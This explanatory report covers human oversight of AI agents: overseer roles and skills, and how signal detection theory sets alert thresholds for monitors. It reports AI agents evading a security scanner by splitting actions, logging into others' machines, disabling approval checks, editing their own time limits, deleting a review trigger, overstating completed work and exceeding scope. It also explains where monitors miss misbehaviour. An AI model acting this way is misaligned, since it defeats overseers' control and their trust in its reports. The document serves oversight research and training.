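# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems: the skills it takes and how exercises test them

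## What does overseeing an autonomous AI system involve?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anyone whose job includes this is an overseer, whatever their job title. The practice is older than modern AI. Pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room staff supervise power plants that run largely by themselves. Companies, governments and armed forces now also run AI agents, which are AI models with access to software tools that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. A run can last minutes or days.

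Laws and ethical guidelines often call for human oversight without saying what the human is supposed to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. A clerk who happens to notice a strange invoice is useful, but oversight has to be deliberate, so the clerk's employer has none until it gives somebody the job, the training and a position in the organisation from which to act.

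### Why an agent is harder to check than a chatbot

A chatbot returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. If the person notices that the answer is wrong, they can discard it before it has any effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent may have already altered a database or spent money by the time anyone reads its final report.

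The user gives the agent a task and also leaves it to decide how to do that task, which Passi and Singh (2026) describe in *The Oversight Fallacy* as delegating discretion. The agent turns the user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong while the result still looks fine.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory provides an example. Researchers gave an agent data on the movement of fruit flies to find out how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted error and the agent passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed its steps. If the fly had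 been less typical, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong answer in an equally tidy file.

The overseer of an agent has to pay attention to its trajectory, the full sequence of steps in one run. Reading trajectories is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on the simple question of which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour of reading.

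Checking steps one at a time can miss an unacceptable outcome when each step looks acceptable. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a model used inside the company that could work alone for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked one of its attempts to reach other systems' private solutions, the model split the forbidden action into pieces that the scanner did not recognise. OpenAI paused access to the model and built an automated monitor (software, often itself an AI model, that scans an agent's activity and raises alerts) to read the whole trajectory as it unfolds. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who looks more closely and may let the work continue if the behaviour was acceptable and the alert was a false alarm.

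A hypothetical logistics firm uses AI agents to place orders with suppliers and reroute shipments between warehouses, in 10,000 runs a day. A run begins when stock falls low or a lorry is late. The agent checks stock levels and prices, chooses a supplier or a route, makes the booking and records what it did. Most runs are routine and correct, but an agent might order ten times too much, or split one large order into several small ones, each just under the amount that needs a manager's approval. If every run left a log as long as Magentic-One's, the firm would need more than 600 people reading full time to get through one day's logs.

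### Supervisory control

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago with aircraft, power plants and other systems that a computer controls from moment to moment. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a US National Research Council workshop about such systems, uses the term supervisory control for the human's remaining work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

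The term "human supervisor" comes from an analogy with managing people. A boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the boss. A person supervising a machine likewise sees and acts through the computer. In the simplest case, a lift operator notices a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. At the logistics firm it would go like this:

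1. Planning: staff decide which orders the agents may place and up to what value.
2. Instructing: they write those limits into the agents' instructions and permissions.
3. Monitoring: they watch the runs and make small adjustments.
4. Intervening: they break into a run that has gone wrong and stop or redirect it.
5. Learning: they use what happened to plan better.

The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take moments, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and lessons reach the planning stage only after a long delay. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. That seems right for agents, because a strange order on the screen could come from a vague instruction, a faulty price feed or the agent's own bad plan, and each calls for a different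 remedy.

Much of the 1984 account also applies to overseeing AI agents. The supervisor cannot know everything that is going on, and the work is intermittent and mostly mental. Trust also affects how supervisors behave. A supervisor who distrusts a system, even a sound one, spends time rechecking its small functions and may end up doing the job by hand. But Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind computers that carry out instructions, with people setting the subgoals. An AI agent sets many of its own subgoals, so its overseer has to judge the plan as well as the execution.

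Sheridan and Hennessy also wanted the machine to give its supervisor all the information needed for a decision and no more. Agent software often fails to do this. Passi and Singh find that many designs start from what is easy to display, such as a scrolling log of the agent's tool use, which does little to help a user notice when the agent accepts false information and builds on it.

### In the loop and on the loop

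A person overseeing a running agent may be in the loop, where they approve each action before the agent takes it, or on the loop, where they let the agent proceed but watch it and can intervene.

As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gain experience, they tend to approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure passed 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to stepping in when it matters. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow,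 stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users pay attention, but they are weak evidence that those users would catch an agent doing harm.

Requiring a person to approve every action is also weak protection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) relays a test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with the agent and were asked, partway through, to approve one plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user, would have blocked 89% of those commands. In August 2026, the company made that mode the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans. The figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product, and paid testers may take less care than people whose own files are at stake. Even so, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to treat an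 approval button as oversight in itself.

For the logistics firm, arithmetic nearly settles the matter. If each run needed a single approval and each approval took one minute, a day's runs would use up about 167 hours, or 21 people doing nothing else for a full shift. The firm will want people on the loop for ordinary runs and in the loop for a chosen few. The obvious candidates are actions that nobody can undo, since a person on the loop may arrive after the harm. Such actions may be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, an email to a customer being one example. (An AI model did the classifying, with limited sight of what happened afterwards, so the figure is rough.)

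### Monitoring and intervention

Whichever position people take, oversight involves monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means gathering and interpreting evidence about what the system is doing. Intervention means changing what the system does, from making a small correction to stopping it completely.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem. The overseer gathers and weighs cues until the evidence justifies acting. Suppose an agent at the logistics firm orders 4,000 pallets of bottled water. The system has to show the size of the order where the overseer can see it, and the overseer has to notice it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly. That interpretation may depend on knowing that a heatwave is forecast, or that the usual order is 400.

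In their account, an overseer can intervene only with the authority, skill, willingness and correct picture of the situation needed to act. The action must also be feasible at that moment, at a tolerable cost. For example, cancelling the water order is cheap only until the supplier loads the lorries.

Overseeing an agent involves knowing what it is doing and intervening when necessary. These depend on each other, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think builders have neglected the first. In the agent systems they observed, builders put more effort into ways to intervene than into helping users see what the agent is doing, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh also stress steering, which means that before a run starts, people limit the folders and services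 an agent can reach, cap its budget, or go through its plan with it. Steering makes some later interventions unnecessary, but it requires the user to foresee what might go wrong.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most useful account of what an overseer needs comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group spanning computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They define "oversight" more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues, leaving out routine monitoring of a system's performance. That distinction is hard to maintain with agents, where a gradual change in routine behaviour may be the first sign of trouble, but their account of effectiveness does not depend on it. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

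The first is epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what the risks are, and what each possible intervention would lead to. The condition fails when a warning leaves the overseer only a few seconds to react, which is too little time to find out what is wrong. It would also fail at the logistics firm if the analyst's screen showed each order separately, so that the split order looked like several small purchases.

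Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it when the stop button does not work or, Sterz and colleagues add, when the workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which tries to secure causal power through engineering. It cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if the Control Room goes down, no job can get output from a model.

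Self-control means that overseers can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), who study oversight as a target for attackers in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, add that coercion also undermines self-control, because an overseer under threat is carrying out somebody else's decisions.

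The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. An extreme example of failing this condition is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts of role are a milder and surely more common problem. A planner at the logistics firm whose bonus depends on punctual deliveries has a reason not to check closely how the agents achieve them.

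Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together are what philosophers usually require for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. A company that puts someone's name on a rota but gives them neither the information nor the power to act therefore has someone to blame for what the agents do, but has not made that person responsible for it. Passi and Singh describe that person's position with an existing phrase, "moral crumple zone".

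The four conditions come from a conceptual analysis and do not show how often real people succeed. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. Competence is not one of the conditions, but Sterz and colleagues think an overseer without the necessary skills is unlikely to meet them at all.

### The people involved

Oversight of a large system is rarely one person's job. At the logistics firm it falls to four kinds of people.

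The user is the planner who sets the agents' tasks and approves the few orders that need approval. The planner knows the business best and is often the first to suspect that an order makes no sense. However, some users have no oversight duties. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while trained staff watch the exchange for signs of danger.

The on-call analyst receives the automated monitor's alerts, reads the trajectory behind each one and decides, often within minutes, whether it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rule for this kind of work. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within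 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident lead takes over when a problem is bigger than one run. If the analyst finds forty split orders instead of one, the incident lead has to find out how far the trouble has spread, decide whether to suspend every ordering agent, and keep warehouses and suppliers informed. The analyst escalates the problem, which means passing it to someone with more authority or knowledge.

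The executive decides whether the system keeps running and under what conditions. A day without the agents would delay deliveries and perhaps lose the firm customers, and a night-shift analyst has no authority to accept that loss. OpenAI made a decision of similar scale in the summer of 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

One person may fill several of these roles. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to read scans and also overrides its mistakes, while a committee decides which groups of patients the tool may be used for. Adding people does not necessarily make a system safer. Gaube and colleagues mapped the oversight of a hiring system and found two officially designated overseers, with a risk that each would leave the problem to the other.

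## What skills does an overseer need?

The job involves eight skills. Four help an overseer notice a behavioural anomaly, which is conduct by an agent that departs from its task, its permitted scope or its usual pattern. These are a working model of how the agent operates and fails, knowledge of its normal behaviour, the ability to read logs and trajectories, and trust in proportion to evidence. The fifth, diagnosis, connects noticing an anomaly to acting on it. The other three are judgement under time pressure, safe use of stop and isolation controls, and clear escalation. Overseers use these once someone has to act, and they matter most for strategic decisions, which are choices about whether and on what terms a system keeps running. The list draws on military training research and studies of people who use AI agents, but no study has validated it as a whole.

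### Skills from air and missile defence

Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile defence system supervise automation that helps them identify aircraft and missiles and decide whether to fire. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) tried to determine which skills this takes. They used published research to draw up a provisional set of skills and list eight problems that hamper supervisors, such as tunnel vision. They then interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, who sorted the problems by how badly each could damage a mission. The interviewers also asked how each problem appears in an air battle, what causes it and what it leads to.

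Drzymala and colleagues settled on six skills: managing the crew's resources, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance. The soldiers rated an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most damaging problem, at an average of 6.9 out of 8. For instance, an operator may know which settings to change after an order but not how the change affects the system's performance. The researchers call system understanding a bedrock of the other skills, and they recommend teaching operators why things happen rather than adding more procedures.

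Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, scored only 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had made them alert to it in firing decisions. They may be overconfident, since the specialists who knew the system best worried about automation bias more than their colleagues did. The interviews also suggest that the bias often starts with missing knowledge. An operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the system has no reason to doubt what is on the screen. These findings are the opinions of 29 people, in groups too small to compare statistically, and they do not show that training these skills improves performance.

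In *There's no "I" in HAT* (human-agent teaming), Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues examine which skills that help human teams succeed also apply to teams that include artificial agents. They distinguish taskwork (doing the job) from teamwork (working well with others). In their framework, the human needs more skill as the agent takes on more tasks and riskier ones, and as the team becomes more complex, for example when one person manages several agents at a distance. Everyone who works with an agent needs to understand its capabilities and the roles in the team. When the agent has more responsibility, the human also needs adaptability and well-calibrated trust.

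Rebensky and colleagues usefully treat knowing how often to check as part of the skill of monitoring. An overseer has to check often enough to catch mistakes while leaving time for other work. But their framework relies on an analogy with human teammates, and they warn that people wrongly expect agents to behave like humans. Experience of managing staff may therefore help an overseer assign work to an agent but mislead them about when it will fail.

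### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

The fieldwork by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, concerns AI agents directly. They followed biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, and they describe four components of effective oversight:

- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do
- observation of its actions
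- control over how it works
- intervention in time to prevent serious failure.

Intervention depends on the other three components. People exercise all four by auditing a run afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it before it starts. Auditing exposed the agent that had used one fruit fly to represent the whole group.

The laboratory's example of monitoring uses a different task, in which an agent labels each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg is on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checks a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this pattern is missing, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins.

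A subtler error can pass that check. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. The overseer needs to know about software as well as flies to catch this.

To steer the agent, the scientists had to decide how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, and left it to guess the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions, but writing it required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, and they worried that they were giving away the solution to the test. A person who steers well can pick out the few constraints that are essential to the method.

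The laboratory team studied finished runs and did not watch agents continuously, so the fieldwork is good evidence of what experts look for, but it does not show how well anyone keeps up with a running agent.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An overseer with a **working model of the agent** can predict where it is likely to fail. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer with a good working model would have asked beforehand whether the agent could change its own limits. Without one, an overseer assumes that a written instruction will stop the agent, and may accept the agent's explanations of its actions, which are often incomplete or wrong.

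**Knowledge of normal behaviour** lets an overseer say what is odd about a run. At the logistics firm, an experienced analyst knows how often the agents usually change suppliers. A newcomer tends to query everything unusual or nothing at all. Patriot crews similarly must know which of several operating modes the system is in and what it should do next. Drzymala and colleagues list ignoring alerts or turning them off as signs that an operator lacks this knowledge.

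**Reading logs and trajectories** well means comparing what the agent reported with what it did and found. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. An agent can also give a correct answer with a false account of its work. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right essay title but also claimed, without support, to have independently verified every constraint in the question.

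Evidence of an error is often available. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases.

People often miss such evidence too. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors in long lists of steps. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide the errors. Some participants in *When Should Users Check?* passed over the original mistake because the agent had kept working and they expected it to correct itself. Many people also do not read the whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they relied on spot-checks and rules of thumb.

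Better tools can make up for some lack of skill. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long runs, eight people answered 93% of questions about trajectories correctly, against 80% with a standard dashboard. Most of the questions asked what the agent had done, which is easier than finding an error that nobody has pointed out. But the new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

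**Trust in proportion to evidence** means relying on an agent for what it has shown it can do and checking its other work more closely. The firm's planner might trust the agents to reroute lorries but not to choose new suppliers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people often trusted defective code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

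Their caution also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The last figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

### Finding the cause

**Diagnosis** means forming an idea of what might be wrong and finding evidence that would confirm or rule it out. One task in the same experiment asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. An overseer could reveal the defect by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a total of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

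The most common weakness was generic checking, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it as such in 30.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 44 runs in which a verification step let an error through. The errors had started as wrong decisions, invented facts, garbled handovers between agents, misread observations or faulty briefs. An overseer would need different checks for different errors, such as tracing an invented fact to its supposed source or comparing a faulty brief with the user's request.

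A recurring problem is also a sign of poor diagnosis. In some of the runs, agents caught in a loop made a new plan that changed their next action but not the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form. An analyst at the logistics firm could make the same mistake by cancelling a duplicate order without noticing that the agent still treats the warehouse as empty and will order again.

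### Deciding what to do

**Judgement under time pressure** is the ability to choose a proportionate action before the cause is clear. Overseers need it because careful diagnosis takes time, and a running agent can do more damage in the meantime. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Following this, the analyst would immediately hold the order for 4,000 pallets, but could let a slightly odd lorry route continue while reading the log.

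People who lack this judgement may stop everything at the first alert or freeze. Patriot soldiers described operators who spent so long trying to understand one piece of information that they neglected other tasks and responded late.

**Using stop and isolation controls safely** requires knowing what each control does and what it leaves running. At the logistics firm, pausing an agent prevents further steps, revoking its credentials locks it out of other systems, and isolating it cuts its connections while keeping its records for inspection. None of these recalls an order that a supplier has already accepted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks might not work well on agents, and that some of their actions may be impossible to reverse. An unskilled overseer presses stop and assumes the incident is over, and may also stop an agent halfway through a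 stock transfer, so that the goods appear in neither warehouse's records.

**Clear escalation** means telling the next person what happened, what remains uncertain, what the overseer has already stopped, and which decision is needed by when. The overseer also has to know who can make that decision. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun. In Patriot crews, confusion about roles can lead to late reports and poor communication, and even experienced operators can become overloaded if they habitually take on other people's tasks. Similarly, an analyst might correct forty split orders one by one without reporting them. Each correction is right, but nobody who can suspend the agents learns of the pattern.

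### Why a good analyst may make poor strategic decisions

Detecting anomalies mostly requires knowledge of the agent, while strategic decisions also require knowledge of the organisation around it. For instance, before suspending the ordering agents, someone has to know how many orders the staff could place by hand, which even an analyst who is excellent at reading trajectories may not know.

Temperament also matters. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person's willingness to intervene depends on their tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, neither of which comes from reading logs. An analyst may see the problem clearly and still hesitate to halt a profitable system.

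In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants failed to fix the defect in 4 of the 30 cases where they recognised it. This small example suggests that detecting a problem and responding to it take different skills, but repairing code is very different from suspending a business process, and none of these studies tested the same people on both detection and strategic decisions. The case for separating the two skills rests mainly on what each task demands. They also overlap, because an executive must understand the agents well enough to question the analyst's account, just as Patriot crews need situational awareness for every other part of their work.

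### Must an overseer be an expert in the agent's task?

Passi and Singh say that organisations using agents in science and other high-stakes settings should identify the domain expertise needed to judge the agents' work. Ditz and colleagues allow for overseers who are trained to detect AI failures but are not experts in the task.

The experiment with the coding agent suggests that domain expertise helps. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, participants rated their own programming ability, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a data-science competition, also found that human domain knowledge supplied what agents lacked, although that evidence is more about improving an agent's work than catching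 its failures.

Expertise is not enough on its own. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), seven of nine novices and four of six experts failed to notice a circularity in the data labels in work that otherwise looked complete. The groups are too small to show much about how novices and experts differ. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that IT professionals noticed problems no more often than general users. They also found that experts tended to judge an agent's output and not its conduct, and that people who asked sceptical questions tended to notice more.

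Some indirect evidence supports training people to spot failures. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They had hardly had time to become better programmers, and they checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Practice may explain some of the gain, and participants may also have suspected that the tasks contained traps. All of them knew some Python, so the result is only weak evidence about overseers with no knowledge of the task. None of these studies directly compared domain experts with trained non-experts, which would be necessary to settle the dispute.

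The skills an overseer needs probably depend on the anomaly. Someone trained to read trajectories can see that an agent has extended its own time limit or split an order to avoid approval, but recognising that one fly cannot stand in for the group takes some knowledge of the science. The logistics firm could sensibly use an analyst who knows how agents fail, with a planner on call who knows the business. Ditz and colleagues describe a similar division in medicine, where one person monitors the system's technical performance across many cases and medical professionals judge individual outputs.

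Both kinds of skill can fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities needed for reliable oversight. If they are right, a planner who hands all the ordering to agents will gradually get worse at spotting orders that make no sense.

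## How can an overseer tell abnormal behaviour from ordinary behaviour?

Ordinary and abnormal runs can look alike, as with the order for 4,000 pallets of water before a heatwave. An analyst who queries every odd order will have little time for other work, but waiting for certainty will mean missing real breaches. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off and lets an organisation calculate how much time each policy would take and how many breaches it would miss.

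### Detection as a decision under noise

Signal detection theory applies when someone must sort cases into two kinds using uncertain evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may mean that a person is angry or only concentrating. For an overseer, the two kinds are runs that contain a breach (the signal) and harmless runs (the noise). Runs with a breach look more suspicious on average, but some of them look routine, and some harmless runs look strange.

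The overseer raises an alarm when a run looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold. When a run contains a real breach, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When a run is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of breaches that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that do.

A lower threshold raises both rates and a higher one reduces both. To get more hits without more false alarms, the overseer has to become better at telling the two kinds of run apart. The theory calls this ability sensitivity and measures it as d' (pronounced "d prime"):

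d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations (a unit of spread), so a rate of 50% gives 0. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of an observer with a hit rate of 93% (z of about 1.5) and a false alarm rate of 31% (z of about −0.5), whose d' is therefore 2. Someone who is only guessing has a d' of 0. For the formula to measure sensitivity alone, suspicion must follow a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal widths are doubtful for some tasks.

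Sensitivity and the threshold need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Similarly, telling analysts to be more careful may produce more correct alarms and more false ones. Showing them the usual size of an order next to the current one is more likely to help them tell unusual orders from ordinary ones.

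### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 5 of the logistics firm's 10,000 daily runs contain a serious breach. The base rate, meaning the share of all runs in which something is really wrong, is then 0.05%. The firm's automated monitor catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, which gives it a d' of 3.3. On an average day:

- it catches 4.5 of the 5 breaches
- it also flags about 200 of the 9,995 harmless runs
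- the analysts receive about 204 alerts, of which 2.2% are real
- at five minutes each, the alerts take 17 hours to review.

The monitor is good, but there are 2,000 harmless runs for every breach, so even a small error rate on harmless runs means false alerts far outnumber real ones.

Test results can hide this problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of which contained misbehaviour. With that mixture, 98% of the alerts from the firm's monitor would be real. The tested models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Most were fairly cheap, since a monitor has to read so much, and stronger models may do better.

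Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on about 150,000 examples of known misbehaviour. The training mainly improved its detection of similar misbehaviour and did not reliably help with unfamiliar kinds. A firm therefore cannot assume that a monitor will catch new breaches at the same rate as last year's.

### Where to set the threshold

The firm can move the monitor's threshold without changing its sensitivity. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, three possible settings would give these daily results:

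| Setting | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts | Share real | Breaches missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 10% | 98% | 1,004 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 84 hours |
| Current threshold | 2% | 90% | 204 | 2.2% | 0.5 | 17 hours |
| High threshold | 0.1% | 60% | 13 | 23% | 2 | 1 hour |

The high threshold gives analysts the most believable alerts and misses two breaches a day. The best setting depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs. In signal detection theory, the overseer should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is in a breach than in a harmless run) exceeds:

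(harmless runs ÷ breaches) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold should be higher when breaches are rare and lower when missing one is more harmful. The firm's current threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, which is the best choice if a missed breach is about 550 times as bad as a false alarm, equivalent to losing 46 hours of an analyst's time. A breach that commits the firm to thousands of unwanted pallets is surely worse than that, so the firm should lower the threshold if it has the staff to read the extra alerts. Another option is to lower it only for actions that nobody can undo.

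In practice, the firm will not know exactly how much harm a missed breach will do. One breach may be a duplicate order that the supplier cancels free of charge, while another may empty an account. Lynn and colleagues point out that researchers usually study uncertain evidence and uncertain consequences separately, although many real decisions involve both. For example, a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy has an ambiguous scan and can't easily predict the patient's outcome.

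A second reading can reduce false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. At the firm, the monitor would do the first reading and an analyst the second. If the analyst had the same hit and false alarm rates as the monitor and made independent mistakes, the analyst would escalate about eight of the 204 alerts, half of them real. This estimate is optimistic because the same odd features can mislead both, and people often miss misbehaviour even when they look for it.

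### What to look for

Two studies of coding agents in ordinary use give the best available figures on how often anomalies occur. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the lab's own work. An AI judge checked each session for two kinds of misconduct, whether or not the user had complained.

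**Actions outside the permitted scope** are the most common anomaly in the first study. Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes and did more than the developer had asked in 10% (an episode could have several labels). One agent was asked for a minimal change to a database and expanded it into a full migration workflow. Others treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

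**Unusual network or credential use** includes logins to unfamiliar systems and requests for wider permissions. For example, OpenAI's long-running model started logging in to other machines after a resource disappeared. It also tried and failed, without good reason, to log in to some belonging to other employees.

**Unexpected contact between agents** matters because one agent may be able to do something that another isn't allowed to do. At the logistics firm, an ordering agent that has reached its spending limit might ask a routing agent to make the purchase. OpenAI's model once started a second coding agent with approval checks switched off, to reach a tool it could have reached with them on. Neither study reports separately how often agents contacted each other or used credentials unusually.

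**Reports that overstate finished work** made up 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. Transluce found such overstatement in 34.7% of the public sessions and judged 1.8% of sessions severe, meaning the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In the lab's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

**Weakened review** means that an agent, without permission, avoids a check on its work or makes the check easier to pass. Transluce found this in 14.7% of public sessions (1.9% severe) and 0.7% of its own sessions (none severe). One agent was supposed to coordinate other agents and leave the coding to them. When an automatic check blocked it from making changes itself, it deleted the check's trigger. Agents often reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic", especially for a change they considered minor.

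Tang and colleagues' percentages are shares of the episodes developers objected to, while Transluce's are shares of sessions. Both studies use a public collection called SWE-chat, so they overlap. In Transluce's study, one user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of weakened review, almost half the total. This may be because the user had written detailed review rules that the agents could break, whereas a session with no review process cannot contain a breach.

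The figures show how much the base rate can vary. If 1.9% of the logistics firm's runs contained a serious breach, as in the public sessions, the same monitor would produce about 367 alerts a day, 47% of them real. An organisation therefore needs to estimate its own base rate, for example by having experts read a random sample of runs that raised no alert.

Tang and colleagues found that the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of the episodes, and that 0.07% (11 episodes) caused damage that was hard to reverse. But people supplied much of the protection. In the few episodes where the log showed how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and the developer had to object in 91%.

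### Why whole trajectories reveal more than single actions

As the split orders show, steps that each look acceptable can add up to a breach. OpenAI suggests that a monitor should check both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence is working towards.

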